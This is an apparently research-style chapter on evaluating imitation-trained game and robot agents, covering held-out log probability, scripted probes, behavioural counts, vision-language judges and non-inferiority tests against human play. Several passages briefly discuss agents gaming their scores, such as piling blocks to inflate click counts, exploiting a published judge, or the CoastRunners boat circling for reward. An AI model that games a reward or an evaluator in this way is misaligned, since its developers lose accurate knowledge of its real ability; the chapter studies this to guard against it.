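Researchers can test how well a cloned agent predicts human actions in recordings it did not train on. At each instant, they take the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the human's action. This log probability is 0 if the agent was certain of the action, −0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and −4.6 if it was 0.01. The agent's score is the average over all instants, and a score closer to zero means better predictions. The score is the behavioural cloning loss with the sign reversed, averaged over instants instead of recordings.

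Like that loss, the average gives every instant the same weight. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* illustrates the problem with a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction where the player must turn the right way. Suppose a recording has 200 steps, and 199 of them are steps along the corridor:

| Agent | Probability of each forward step | Probability of the correct turn | Average log probability |
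|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.108 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.105 |
| C | 0.91 | 0.50 | −0.097 |

Agent B has learned which way to turn, while A and C guess. If mistakes in the corridor only cause short delays, B reaches the goal nearly every time and the others reach it half the time. But C has the best score, because its tiny improvements on 199 easy steps add up to more than B's large improvement on the turn.

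Playhouse recordings have the same imbalance. The player does nothing at many instants, and predicting one of those instants counts as much as predicting a grasp, which may happen only once in an interaction.

A score can also be high because it measures a kind of action that is easy to get right. In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model to work out a player's key presses and mouse movements from video. One version was 96 percent accurate on mouse buttons, but its keyboard accuracy was 39 percent and its mouse movements had almost no correlation with the player's. When the model could also see a tenth of a second of later video, keyboard accuracy rose to 73 percent and the mouse movements matched well, but button accuracy stayed at 96 percent and so did not reflect the improvement.

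### How small errors compound

When an agent is tested on held-out recordings, it receives what the human saw at each step, even if its previous prediction was wrong, so it never encounters the results of its own mistakes. In real play, a wrong turn changes the next image, and the agent may soon face situations that no human recorded.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and never recovers from one. It makes εT wrong predictions on average over T recorded steps. In play, a mistake spoils all the remaining steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about εT²/2 when εT is small. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps gives an average of 0.1 wrong predictions on the recording but about 5 spoiled steps in play. Doubling the episode length doubles the number of wrong predictions and roughly quadruples the number of spoiled steps. Real agents sometimes recover,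 so this is close to a worst case.

*Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020), which describes an entry to an earlier Minecraft competition, notes that people commonly cite this mismatch as the main limitation of cloning. One remedy is to let the agent play, then ask an expert for the right action in the situations it reached. The entrants had no expert to ask, and the rules banned additional data.

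In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead let an agent practise after it had learned from 6,044 human recordings. It played sixteen purpose-built games in which programs scored its actions. Its success rate on 300 Minecraft tasks rose from 10.5 to 38.3 percent. The practice gave the agent both new situations and feedback on success, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

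### Scripted probes and the height of a lift

A scripted probe task pairs a fixed instruction with a hand-written program that checks for success. Researchers can run probes automatically during training. They can also write separate probes for lifting objects, counting them and answering questions, so the results are easier to interpret than a log probability.

The programmer of a scripted test has to turn ordinary words such as "lift the object" into exact thresholds, and the choice can change which agent looks better. Suppose one agent lifts every object 25 centimetres, while another lifts half of them 60 centimetres and drops the rest. At a threshold of 20 centimetres, the first agent passes every time and the second passes half the time. At 30 centimetres, the first agent never passes, so the second looks better. A person watching would probably count all the first agent's attempts as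 successes.

Answers to open-ended questions are even harder to check with a script. When asked "what are you looking at right now", an agent could truthfully name any of several objects or describe the whole room.

A high score on a probe also shows little about abilities the probe doesn't test. An engineer could design an agent that lifts the named object perfectly but can't type, so it couldn't tell a setter what colour something was. Its high score on the lifting probe would be badly misleading, even if that probe had agreed well with human judgement for earlier agents. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* adds that researchers can't know which probes will agree with human judgement until they have done the work of writing them.

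Scripted checks are still common for game agents, but they favour tasks whose results are easy to count. All 300 Minecraft tasks in *Player-1* involve combat or harvesting. *Player-1* built its own practice games partly because scoring programs are hard to write for a wide range of commercial games.

### Counting clicks, movement and time

Milani and colleagues suggest following an agent's progress on the BASALT tasks with simple counts that don't check the task itself. The number of right mouse clicks approximates the number of blocks placed, because players seldom use that button for anything else. The number of steps with a movement key pressed approximates distance travelled, and episode length gives a rough idea of how hard the task is.

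| Task | Average length of human episodes | Typical right clicks |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 60 seconds | Not useful for this task |
| MakeWaterfall | 84 seconds | 20–40 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 119 seconds | 20–40 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 391 seconds | About 180 |

Behavioural counts can reveal failure. An agent that never moves probably hasn't found a cave, and one that places no blocks hasn't built a house. An agent that finishes a house in ten seconds has probably failed too.

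Behavioural counts are weak evidence of success. An agent that presses keys at random may click and move a great deal, and an agent walking into a wall holds down a movement key without going anywhere. Emptying a water bucket takes one click, so a total of 30 clicks doesn't show whether the agent made a waterfall. Milani and colleagues say that an episode of about the usual length could be a good sign but is clearly not definitive.

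An agent can also match the human total for an action while taking it at the wrong times. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) examines agents cloned from people playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about their cards. The clones learned to play cards they had received no hint about, as people sometimes do, but not in the same situations. A count of such plays could make a clone look human even though it had not learned the reason for them.

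Milani and colleagues warn against training on these counts. An agent trained this way could pile blocks beside the village path until it reached 180 right clicks. Once developers reward a count, it also becomes less useful for monitoring, because a normal value is no longer evidence of normal play.

### Comparing the measures with live judgement

DeepMind tested log probability, scripted probes and the STS against interactive evaluation on a set of Playhouse agents. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the agents on two measures and ignores the distances between their scores. Without ties, the formula is:

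ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they have no overall tendency to agree, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Measure | Rank correlation with interactive evaluation | p-value | Pairs of agents in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 0.46 | 0.045 | About 66% |
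| Scripted probes | 0.64 | 0.003 | About 73% |
| STS | 0.81 | Below 0.001 | About 81% |

The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the measure had no relation to live scores. The last column is an estimate that assumes the scores roughly follow bell curves. Guessing would put 50 percent of pairs in the right order.

The ranking of the three measures is plausible, but the correlations are less precise than they look. The p-values imply that the comparison covered about 19 agents, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 0 to 0.75 for log probability and 0.55 to 0.9 for the STS. Because all three correlations come from the same agents, a direct test of the differences could be more precise than these ranges suggest, but the paper doesn't report one.

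Live scores also vary with the setter and the session, which limits how well any measure can match them. This may help explain why log probability and the probes both agreed better with the STS than with interactive evaluation. These two automatic measures had no statistically significant correlation with each other.

### What a correlation near 0.8 still allows

A measure can have a high rank correlation and still misorder agents of similar quality. If it ranks ten agents but swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on, its rank correlation is still 0.94.

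Under the same bell-curve model, a measure as good as the STS ranks two agents correctly about 98 percent of the time when their live scores are two standard deviations apart, but only about 58 percent of the time when they are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Developers often have to compare agents this close, because most changes to an agent make a small difference.

The correlation also depends on which agents are compared. DeepMind's comparison included deliberately weakened agents, such as one without vision and others trained on a quarter or a sixteenth of the data. Almost any sensible measure will rank these below a good agent, which raises the correlation.

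Suppose a measure ranks four strong agents above four weak ones but reverses the correct order within each group. Its rank correlation over the eight agents is 0.52, higher than the 0.46 for log probability. Among the four strong agents alone, the correlation is −1, so a developer who used this measure to pick the best strong agent would choose the worst.

The Playhouse results show signs of a milder version of this problem. Many of the strong agents had nearly the same log probability, close to the best achievable, so the measure mainly separated the weak ones. The researchers found the automatic measures useful for spotting a particularly bad agent but too noisy to trust above a certain level of ability. They report that the STS remained sensitive across the whole range but don't give a separate correlation for the strong agents.

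They also suggest choosing STS scenarios for their effect on the correlation. This could improve the suite, but the new correlation should be measured on agents that weren't used to choose the scenarios. Otherwise the scenarios may only fit the quirks of about 19 agents.

### Robots that never start

Several studies from 2026 tested offline measures on imitation-trained robots. Their exact numbers won't apply to games, but the robots learn in much the same way as game agents. Most of these studies measure error, so a useful measure should correlate negatively with success.

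*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) trained four kinds of agent on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a robot arm picking up a ball and dropping it in a basket, then compared 82 saved versions on 25 held-out demonstrations and 930 real attempts. Within each kind of agent, lower error on the held-out actions was associated with more success (rank correlations from −0.23 to −0.88), but the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among agents trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not usefully predict which would do better.

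Kinds of agent with higher error tended to succeed more often. Cowling compared five groups, counting one kind twice because he had trained it on two versions of the recordings. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90. The group with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts over all training sizes. Five groups are very few, and Cowling measured their errors over different lengths of time, which explains part of the correlation.

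SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared more cleanly because their errors covered the same number of steps. With 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 percent of attempts and π0.5 in 73 percent. The difference was almost entirely due to attempts in which SmolVLA's arm never moved. When the arm did move, SmolVLA succeeded 71 percent of the time and π0.5 73 percent.

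Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the human always started moving eventually. Many recordings began with a short pause, during which holding still was the correct prediction. Cowling cut those pauses from the training data for the group that had succeeded least, and its success rate in matched comparisons rose from 5 to 49 percent. The held-out scores did not predict this gain. The example training code that Milani and colleagues released for BASALT also removes moments when the player did nothing, which may reduce a similar risk in Minecraft.

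Held-out loss was misleading in another way for agents that produce actions by gradually removing random noise. Their training loss measures how well they remove noise at every noise level, so it doesn't directly measure the error in the final action. In Cowling's tests, this loss rose two- to fivefold during training while the error in the final actions stayed level or fell by up to 29 percent. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a simulated chess-playing robot trained on 100 demonstrations. The version with the lowest held-out loss never succeeded, but the success rate reached 10 percent later in training.

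Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, searched more widely for a substitute. They trained 281 agents to grasp a network connector with a robot hand and plug it in, ran about 1,700 real trials, and calculated 67 offline measures. Across 21 versions of one kind of agent, held-out loss was effectively uncorrelated with successful insertion (+0.08). Successful insertion correlated much more strongly, at −0.70 to −0.80, with five measures of how short, direct and smooth the predicted movements were.

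Those five measures agreed so closely that they amount to one useful measure. It worked only within that kind of agent, and none of the 67 measures reliably predicted whether the hand would pick up the connector. Counts of movement can therefore inform a narrow comparison, but a developer has to test them against real success first.

### Scoring only the decisive moments

Researchers can leave ordinary steps out of the error calculation if they obscure the important ones. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, asked an AI model to watch held-out demonstrations and mark the moments when accuracy mattered most, such as grasping an object or lining it up with a target. They then calculated prediction error only for those moments.

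One study compared error on recordings with task success for 27 agents across a benchmark of 49 simulated robot tasks. Error over whole recordings had a rank correlation of −0.61 with success. Using only the critical moments strengthened the correlation to −0.78, and adjusting for small timing differences and for the way the robot smooths its actions brought it to −0.87. The agent with the lowest error over whole recordings was 42.5 percentage points worse than the best agent, while the full method picked the best one.

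The new measure improved most on ordinary error among five agents trained on different amounts of data. Agents with higher ordinary error tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of +0.90, while the new measure's correlation with success was −0.70. Cowling had found that ordinary error fell as the amount of data increased, so the direction of this relationship can differ between studies.

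The method was less dependable on real robots. It worked well on some tasks, but the results were weaker and less consistent when the training and held-out demonstrations came from different people. The error will also be high when an agent solves a task in a valid way that no demonstration contains.

Huang and colleagues say the method is less suitable for long tasks that depend on planning or memory. Building a house in Minecraft is one such task, because a poor choice of site in the first minute can spoil the result even if the agent then places every block accurately.

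## Trained models as judges

A learned judge is a trained model that scores episodes in place of a human rater. It receives roughly what a rater sees, an instruction and a video, so it can judge tasks that no scripted check covers. In *MCU*, a set of Minecraft tests, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) found their judge 8.1 times as cost-effective as people at labelling 30 samples. On short tasks with clear outcomes, some recent judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. These judges are less reliable when success depends on a small detail or a brief event in a long video.

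### Two ways to build a judge

Researchers can train a judge on human ratings. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, did this for the Playhouse. They started from Flamingo, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. DeepMind already had a large stock of rated episodes from the STS and from human play, and the researchers turned them into questions and answers:

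1. Raters had marked whether each episode succeeded and, if so, when. If they disagreed, the majority decided, and the median of their marked times became the moment of success.
2. The researchers cut each episode into clips of about seven seconds and kept eight frames from each clip.
3. They paired each clip with a question, such as whether the agent had successfully placed the cactus left of the sofa. The right answer was "yes" if the clip ended in a state of success.
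4. They trained Flamingo's visual layers to produce these answers and left its language layers unchanged.

The training set contained 1.4 million clips from 546,887 episodes. The model answers the question for every clip in a new episode, and the episode passes if any answer is "yes".

That last rule makes a wrong pass more likely the longer the episode. If the model wrongly answers "yes" for 5 percent of clips, and its errors are independent, it will pass 14 percent of failed episodes that have three clips and 58 percent of those that last two minutes. The rule also ignores the order of events. An agent that lifts every toy until it reaches the blue duck fails under the STS rules, but would pass under this one with a single correct "yes".

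Du and colleagues compared their Flamingo judge with a model that other researchers had designed specifically for the STS and that took 32 frames from the whole episode at once. The Flamingo judge did better on kinds of instruction missing from the training data, which was why they had started from a general model. A judge that has learned to recognise objects arranged in a row should also have some ability to recognise a circle.

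The other way is to prompt a general vision-language model with the instruction, frames from the video and a rubric. In *SIMA 2*, Gemini scores each video from 0 to 100 for completing the task without unnecessary actions, and a score of 50 or more counts as success. The researchers adjusted the prompt until the scores fit human preferences on a small set of video pairs. Prompting takes far fewer human ratings than training does, but the judge will be less accurate on new videos than on the pairs used to adjust the prompt.

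### MineCLIP and the problem of easy tests

*MineDojo* (2022) introduced an early judge called MineCLIP, along with the Minecraft tasks later used to test SIMA 2. Its developers trained MineCLIP on Minecraft videos from the internet to measure how well a video matches a description, such as "dig a hole". The match score can serve as a reward or, with a threshold, as a verdict.

They compared its verdicts with human labels for 100 successful and 100 failed episodes, using the F1 score:

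F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the judge's passes that people also passed. Recall is the share of people's passes that the judge also passed. MineCLIP's F1 scores show good agreement with people on these tasks, but on an evenly split set, a judge that passes everything would have an F1 of 67 percent, with a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 100 percent.

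The developers also tried five harder tasks, including building a house and building a fence. They mixed 50 YouTube segments for each task with negative examples. Agreement was generally positive but imperfect. This may have been an easier test than judging agents if the negative examples showed different activities, such as fishing, because telling those from house-building only requires recognising the activity. A judge of agents has to tell a house from a failed attempt at one.

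### The Playhouse reward model

Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a judge to use in training agents. Raters watched recordings and marked the moments when a player made progress or slipped back. They made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes.

The model gives a number U, the utility, to everything that has happened up to a given moment. The researchers trained it with the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to two moments in the same episode:

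P(later moment is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(later) − U(earlier)))

A positive mark between the two moments means the later one is better, and a negative mark means it is worse. Raters therefore never had to compare two episodes with different rooms and instructions. The researchers also made artificial failures by swapping an episode's instruction for another, which trained the model to judge behaviour by what the setter asked for.

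During training, the agent's reward at each step was the change in the utility U, so its total reward was the final utility minus the starting utility. An agent that picks up a toy and puts it back therefore gains nothing overall if U returns to its earlier value, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which gained reward by circling.

People then tested the trained agent in live sessions and judged it successful 89 percent of the time, about 93 percent of the human success rate. It also beat the agent trained by imitation alone. The live result is much better evidence than a rise in U would have been, because the verdicts came from people rather than the model that supplied the reward.

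The researchers warn that such a model gives useful judgments only about behaviour close to the current agent's, since raters can mark only what they have seen. They tried updating it on one task, building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, used them to train a reward model and a better agent, then repeated the process with another 66,000 episodes from the better agent. The second agent trained this way scored higher than people on a tower-building version of the STS.

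### An accurate model that taught nothing

NotYourRL, the team that came third in BASALT 2021, trained a reward model on preferences between clips. The team ran short of time and replaced the human judgments with three automatic rules. The rules ranked a clip of human play above a clip of an agent, a clip of an agent above one of random play, and a later clip above an earlier one.

Shah and colleagues report that the model picked the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time on all four tasks. Training on the model's reward brought no visible improvement, and the team left the result out of its submission. The team suggested that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but revealed little about the task.

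The 80 percent figure measures agreement with the rules, which contain nothing about caves or waterfalls. A model could score well by recognising the smooth camera movements of a human player, or scenery that tends to appear late in an episode. The result therefore shows that a judge's accuracy means little until we know where the correct answers came from, but it isn't evidence against reward models trained on human preferences.

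### Automatic judging in Minecraft

MCU, published in 2025, contains 3,452 basic Minecraft tasks and a judge called AutoEval. OpenAI's GPT-4o first writes criteria for the task under six headings: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors and creativity. It then receives one frame in every 30 from the video, looks for evidence on each criterion and gives one of five scores from 0 to 1.

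To check the judge, Zheng and colleagues had 20 expert players compare pairs of videos. The table gives F1 scores for predicting which video the experts preferred:

| Judge | Survival | Building | Crafting | Mining | Exploring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
| AutoEval with MiniCPM | 65 | 43 | 80 | 59 | 53 | 60.0 |
| AutoEval with JarvisVLA | 73 | 62 | 73 | 84 | 65 | 71.4 |
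| AutoEval with GPT-4o | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

Random choices would score about 50, so MineCLIP did worse than guessing on this test, despite its good results in 2022. GPT-4o did best overall but was weak on crafting, where judging depends on small differences between items. The categories average fewer than 50 pairs each, so the category scores are rough.

The abstract of *MCU* reports 91.5 percent alignment with human ratings, which is the average F1 over the six headings. For task progress, the heading closest to what BASALT's raters decided, the F1 is 84. The test excluded every pair that the experts had called a tie or judged bad on both sides, leaving 236 pairs with a clear winner. BASALT's raters called draws in 37 percent of comparisons, so a judge there would face many pairs of the kind this test excluded.

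When experts and the judge scored single videos, their scores for task progress had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.83 between two experts. For creativity, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.69. The judge agreed with experts almost as closely as they agreed with each other, and the experts also agreed less with each other on creativity than on task progress.

The low end of the scale is harder to trust. On MCU's waterfall task, the best score for progress, 0.25, went to a version of VPT that OpenAI had trained to obtain diamonds. That agent receives no instructions. GROOT, which imitates a reference video, scored 0.15, and STEVE-I, which follows written instructions, scored 0.05. Perhaps the criteria gave credit for things any wandering player does. A score of 0.25 here is therefore no evidence that an agent was trying to make a waterfall.

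### A judge for thousands of games

*PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open models on 5,734 games, too many to write a separate scoring program for each. Its judge, Qwen3.5-9B, receives one frame per second and lists events with their times, such as a higher score or a new area. A fixed rule then converts the list into one of five levels, from no progress to completion. If the result looks wrong, a researcher can check the video at the listed time to see whether the event happened.

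Six people rated 60 of the videos. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.624 among the people and 0.605 when the researchers added the judge as a seventh rater. Only six of the 21 pairs of raters include the judge, so this small drop reflects a larger gap between the judge and the people. If everyone rated every video and the spread of ratings stayed about the same, alpha between the judge and a person would average about 0.56.

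Varghese and colleagues also report that the judge came within one level of a human rating 90.4 percent of the time, while two people came within one level of each other 93.0 percent of the time. One level is a generous allowance on a five-level scale. Most models made little progress in most games, so a judge that always answered "minimal" would be within one level whenever the true answer was "none", "minimal" or "partial". The 90.4 percent is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on its own, though the comparison with people is still useful.

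### Judges for robots

Researchers who train robots, like those who train game agents, need to know which recorded attempts succeeded. Some also judge videos from a world model, which predicts what the robot's cameras would show if it took certain actions. *RoboJev* (2026) presents a judge for recorded attempts. *OSCAR* (2026), *GigaWorld-1* (2026) and *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) use judges on predicted videos.

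| Source | What the judge returns | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboJev* | Probability of success | Robot videos with clear labels | 95.2% balanced accuracy on one test set |
| *OSCAR* | Success or failure, progress from 0 to 100, a short reason | 50 successes and 50 failures | Matched 78 of 100 labels |
| *GigaWorld-1* | A score with written reasons | More than 5,000 videos | Same score as people for 87.8% |
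| *RoboAlign-R1* | A score from 0 to 10 | 50 videos | Right order for 87.6% of pairs |

These results can't be used to rank the judges, because the tests differ so much in difficulty. RoboJev's accuracy figures exclude ambiguous community videos, on which human raters would also disagree. The GigaWorld-1 judge was within one level of the human rating 99 percent of the time, but the largest possible error was two levels. Its kappa, weighted by the size of each disagreement, was 0.73.

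OSCAR's developers published separate error rates for successes and failures. Their judge recognised 90 percent of failures but only 66 percent of successes. If a robot's true success rate is p, the judge will report:

observed rate = 0.66p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.56p

A robot that succeeds 80 percent of the time would appear to succeed 55 percent of the time, and one that succeeds 40 percent of the time would appear to succeed 32 percent. The order is right, but the gap between them shrinks to a little over half its true size. The developers measured these error rates on real videos but used the judge on predicted ones, where blurred or vanishing objects could change the rates.

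### Where judges fail

Models also struggle with fine detail in tasks other than crafting. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of quality checks for video games. The best model was right only 45.2 percent of the time when asked to spot unintended visual changes between versions of a game, although models did better at recognising obvious glitches.

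Some faults are hard to see at any resolution. For example, an animation can show a player picking up an apple that never reaches the inventory. *SWE-Game* (2026) tested whether games written by coding agents behaved as intended, using 1,200 behaviours that people had labelled. Programs that ran the game and checked the result reached 92.6 percent balanced accuracy, while a judge watching video reached 78.4 percent. The published figures imply that the video judge missed about a quarter of the defects and the programs missed about 6 percent. The same kind of video judge did much better on visual quality, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's.

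Adding video to a judge's input doesn't always make it more accurate. *BrowserArena* (2025) asked GPT-4o which of two web-browsing agents had done better. GPT-4o matched the human choice 79 percent of the time when given only a written record of the agents' actions, 68 percent when also given moving images of their screens, and 48 percent when given the images alone, even though it reported more confidence in that last case. The test used only 25 tasks, but it is a good reason not to use a judge's stated confidence to decide which verdicts people should check.

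Long episodes add a sampling problem. People took 391 seconds on average to build a BASALT house. Thirty-two evenly spaced frames would be 12 seconds apart, and RoboJev's ten would be about 40 seconds apart. Frames this far apart may be enough to judge the finished house, which stays in place, but they would probably miss the player hitting a villager. A judge can process more frames, but then it has to find one bad second among hundreds of ordinary ones. Luo and colleagues cite a test on 41 hours of footage from game studios in which, on average, only half of the faults a model reported per video were real.

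Literature searches found no study that measured how well video judges count or notice side effects in game episodes. Both matter for BASALT. The animal pen task requires two animals of the same kind, which may never be on screen together, and a broken fence counts against the player even if the camera turns away immediately. Human raters face these difficulties too, but they can rewind. Until such a test exists, researchers should give these questions to people or, where the simulator allows it, to a program that reads the game state.

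### Comparing a judge with a second person

A model judge can't be expected to agree with a human rater much more closely than another person would, so agreement between people is the natural reference. But the comparison has to treat models and people equally. *R³* (2026), which trains robots to reason in words, measured how well three models and three people agreed with the people's majority verdict on 100 written responses. Cohen's kappa was 0.84 to 0.88 for the models and averaged 0.91 for the people. Each person's own vote counted toward the majority, which accounts for some of the gap.

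A fairer method leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. Luo and colleagues recommend the alternative annotator test, a formal procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators on a particular task.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they judge accurately. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) had three models rate robot videos and kept the two that agreed best. Two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so the discarded model could have been the most accurate. The researchers also confirmed their main trend with measures that didn't use a model as a judge, which is more convincing than the agreement.

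In SWE-Game, repeated scores for visual quality from the same judge typically varied by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average difference from human scores was 0.10. Averaging many runs would remove the variation but leave most of the error.

### Testing on unfamiliar agents

A judge that is accurate on the agents in its validation set may be wrong about other agents. PlaySuite's 60 videos came from models that mostly played badly, so they are weak evidence of how the judge would rate a strong player. Several of those models also belong to the same Qwen family as the judge. Luo and colleagues note that language models sometimes prefer their own outputs, so it would be worth checking whether the judge rates Qwen models more generously than people do.

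Researchers can test for this by holding out whole agents, not just episodes. With ratings of five agents, for example, they can train the judge on four, measure its errors on the fifth, and repeat this for each agent. The held-out group should include a scripted agent and human players, because both can succeed in ways that look different from a cloned agent's. A judge that gives lower scores to successful play because it looks awkward would distort a comparison with people, as would a human rater who did the same.

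### Correcting many scores with a few ratings

Researchers don't have to choose between cheap scores and trustworthy ones. They can run the judge on every episode, ask people to rate a random sample, and use the sample to estimate the judge's bias:

corrected rate = judge's average on all episodes + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. If the judge passes 38 percent of all episodes and, on the sample, people pass 12 percentage points more than the judge does, the corrected rate is 50 percent. Unlike a correction with fixed error rates, this one doesn't assume that the judge has the same error rates on a new agent as on earlier ones, because the sample comes from the new agent.

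How much this saves depends on the judge. Suppose an agent truly succeeds half the time, people rate 200 episodes, and the judge scores 2,000 others:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 200 human ratings alone | 3.5 points |
| With a judge that has OSCAR's error rates | 3.4 points |
| With a judge that is right 95% of the time on successes and on failures | 1.9 points |

At full weight, the weaker judge's scores barely improve the estimate, but giving them less weight would reduce the error to about 3 points. With the better judge, 200 human ratings are as informative as about 670 without it. In all three cases, the episodes that people rate have to be chosen at random. If people rate only the episodes where the judge's confidence seemed low, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

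### Can a judge stay out of training?

The BASALT organisers object that any automatic score can become a reward to exploit. The obvious reply is to use the judge only for evaluation.

In the Playhouse study, an agent trained directly on six scripted probes did well on those probes, but raters gave it poor scores on the STS. The agent trained on the learned reward model improved on the probes, on the STS and in live sessions. Training on a judge can therefore produce real improvement, but only a separate evaluation can show that it has.

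SIMA 2's practice in ASKA is harder to assess because Gemini both provided the scores the agent trained on and measured its improvement. At first the agent reached the success threshold on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. It eventually reached it on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced players. Some of that gain could come from fitting Gemini's rubric. In a related experiment, Gemini also set the practice tasks. People then guided the agent through the game's sequence of buildings and tools, where it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This is better evidence because whether a player can build a shelter depends on the game's rules rather than Gemini's scores.

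Training an agent on a judge's scores also makes that judge unreliable for comparing that agent with others. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) trained one agent to dig holes with MineCLIP's reward and another with a different model's reward. The first agent got the higher MineCLIP score, but only that agent had been trained to raise it, so the result doesn't show which agent dug better holes.

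Even if a judge is kept out of training, its errors can affect which agent developers choose. Suppose 100 versions of an agent are equally good, and the judge's biases shift each one's score up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring version will look about 7.5 points better than it is, and developers who choose it will be selecting for the judge's errors. Scoring more episodes won't help if the judge raises the score for the same irrelevant habit every time.

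A laboratory can manage this by using one judge for daily decisions and fresh human ratings for the few versions it keeps. The maintainers of a public benchmark have less control. PlaySuite's judge is an open model with a published prompt, so anyone can train against it. MCU's software lets users train agents on AutoEval's scores, and RoboJev's developers list providing rewards as one of its intended uses. The organisers' objection therefore holds for an open competition whose final ranking depends on a published judge. Entrants could still use a judge during development. Milani and colleagues propose something similar for BASALT, with automatic scores for quick feedback and people for the final evaluation.

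## Testing a claim that an agent matches people

Once people have rated the final episodes, researchers have one score for the agent and another for human players, and they often want to claim that the agent has reached human level. DeepMind's *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* tentatively makes this claim for the STS but doesn't report a test of it. Testing whether the two scores differ significantly can't support the claim.

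### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show parity

An ordinary significance test assumes that two players are equally good and checks whether the results would be surprising if they were. Small studies rarely produce surprising results, so they usually find no significant difference, even between players who differ a lot.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one robot agent succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83 percent) and another in 11 of 17 (65 percent). An ordinary test gives a p-value of roughly 0.2, so the difference isn't significant, yet the second agent could plausibly be 40 points worse. With ten times as many attempts and the same percentages, the difference would be clear. A non-significant difference is therefore not enough to show that an agent matches people, because running fewer attempts makes that result more likely even when the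 agent is worse.

### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims parity. Researchers first choose a margin, Δ, which is the largest shortfall they would accept as unimportant. They then assume that the agent is worse than people by at least Δ, and claim parity only if the results rule this out:

d − 1.645 × SE > −Δ

Here d is the agent's score minus the human score, and SE is the standard error of that difference. The left-hand side is the lower bound, roughly the worst difference still plausible given the results. With the factor 1.645, an agent that is exactly Δ worse than people passes only 5 percent of the time. A small study has a large standard error, so an agent will usually fail the test.

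Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, set out this test for two models given the same data. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) applies it to agents and people who had to figure out how a piece of software worked. An agent passed if the researchers could rule out that it scored more than one point below the top human group on a scale of understanding. Their standard error included variation among the human participants and between an agent's runs.

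Passing this test shows only that the agent is not much worse than people. A claim that its behaviour is human-like needs a second test showing that it is not much better either, because an agent far better than any person doesn't behave like a person.

### Choosing the margin

Researchers have to fix the margin, the largest shortfall they will accept, before they see the results. Otherwise, someone who finds a lower bound of −8 points can set the margin at 10 and claim that the agent matches people.

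Hong and colleagues say the margin should come from knowledge of the field and reflect a difference that matters in practice. *CrownGen* (2025), a study of software for designing dental crowns, does this with human ratings. Expert readers scored 26 cases from 1 to 3, and the researchers set the margin beforehand at 0.10 points, or 5 percent of the scale. They said dental trials commonly allow 10 to 15 percent, but they chose a stricter margin because those trials measured different things.

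*ETA* (2026), a study of language-model agents that use software tools, sets the margin at the largest difference its researchers found between runs that should have performed alike. They fixed it before looking at the result, so they could not choose a margin to suit that result. But this method gives a noisier test a wider margin, and noise should not loosen the standard for claiming that an agent matches people.

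Game agents have no customary margin, so researchers have to explain what a given shortfall would mean. If people succeed 73 percent of the time, then with a 10-point margin, an agent could count as matching them while succeeding 63 percent of the time and failing over a third more often than they do. In SIMA 2's evaluation, newcomers to Minecraft succeeded at about 19 percent of their tasks, so an agent could be within 10 points of them and succeed less than half as often.

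### Ten attempts at one scenario

The test depends on an accurate standard error, which is easy to underestimate when attempts are repeated. In the STS, the ten attempts at each of the 160 scenarios share an instruction, a room and a set of objects, so an agent that doesn't know the word "magenta" may fail all ten attempts at a scenario that uses it. Those ten failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

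The within-scenario correlation, ρ, measures how alike these attempts are. It is 0 if attempts at the same scenario are no more alike than attempts at different ones, and 1 if all ten always have the same result. With n episodes in total, m attempts per scenario and a success rate of p, the standard error is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

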